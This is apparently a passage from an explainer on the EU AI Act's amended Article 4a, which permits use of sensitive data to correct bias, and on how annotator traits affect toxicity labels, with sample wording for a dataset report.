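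The amendment also changed the rules on sensitive data, which in EU law includes ethnicity, political opinions, religion, health and sexual orientation. The AI Act already allowed developers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias. A new Article 4a replaces that provision and extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to developers and users of other AI systems and models. The article doesn't require this wider group to look for bias. The permission applies now, so developers can prepare before the duties begin.

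The data must be strictly necessary, and the team must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must control who has access, keep the data from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The rest of EU data protection law still applies, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

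Privacy advocates worry that even this goes too far. The legal news site Mondaq reported that Europe's data protection authorities supported the aim of the original proposal but listed the wider use of sensitive data among their key concerns. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, says in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the final law "weakens or complicates safeguards" in this area.

The deletion rule makes it harder to study annotator bias later. Maurer and colleagues could reanalyse four old datasets only because somebody had kept records of the annotators' traits. A team that relies on Article 4a should calculate each trait's effect and imbalance before it deletes the records, and publish those figures for groups large enough that nobody in them can be identified. Asking annotators about gaming or their tolerance of insults may avoid some of these restrictions, but asking about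 racism or free speech could reveal a political opinion, which the law treats as sensitive.

The law requires developers to examine data for "possible biases", but to act only on the biases they identify. A developer could check annotators' age and gender, find and correct a difference, and never consider their attitudes. A sensitivity analysis would at least show how much the result depends on what the developer didn't check. The law doesn't require one, and passing the examination it does require wouldn't by itself justify calling the data fair.

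### Wording the claim

In the example of posts about immigrants and pensioners, the team has evidence about party, an estimate of how strong a hidden trait would have to be, and no test of a trained model against trusted labels. Its dataset report could say:

> Weighted by party to match the site's users, these labels mark 30% of posts about immigrants and 25% of posts about pensioners as toxic. An unrecorded annotator trait with about twice the influence of party could explain the whole difference or hide a larger one. The team has not tested whether models trained on these labels treat either group fairly.
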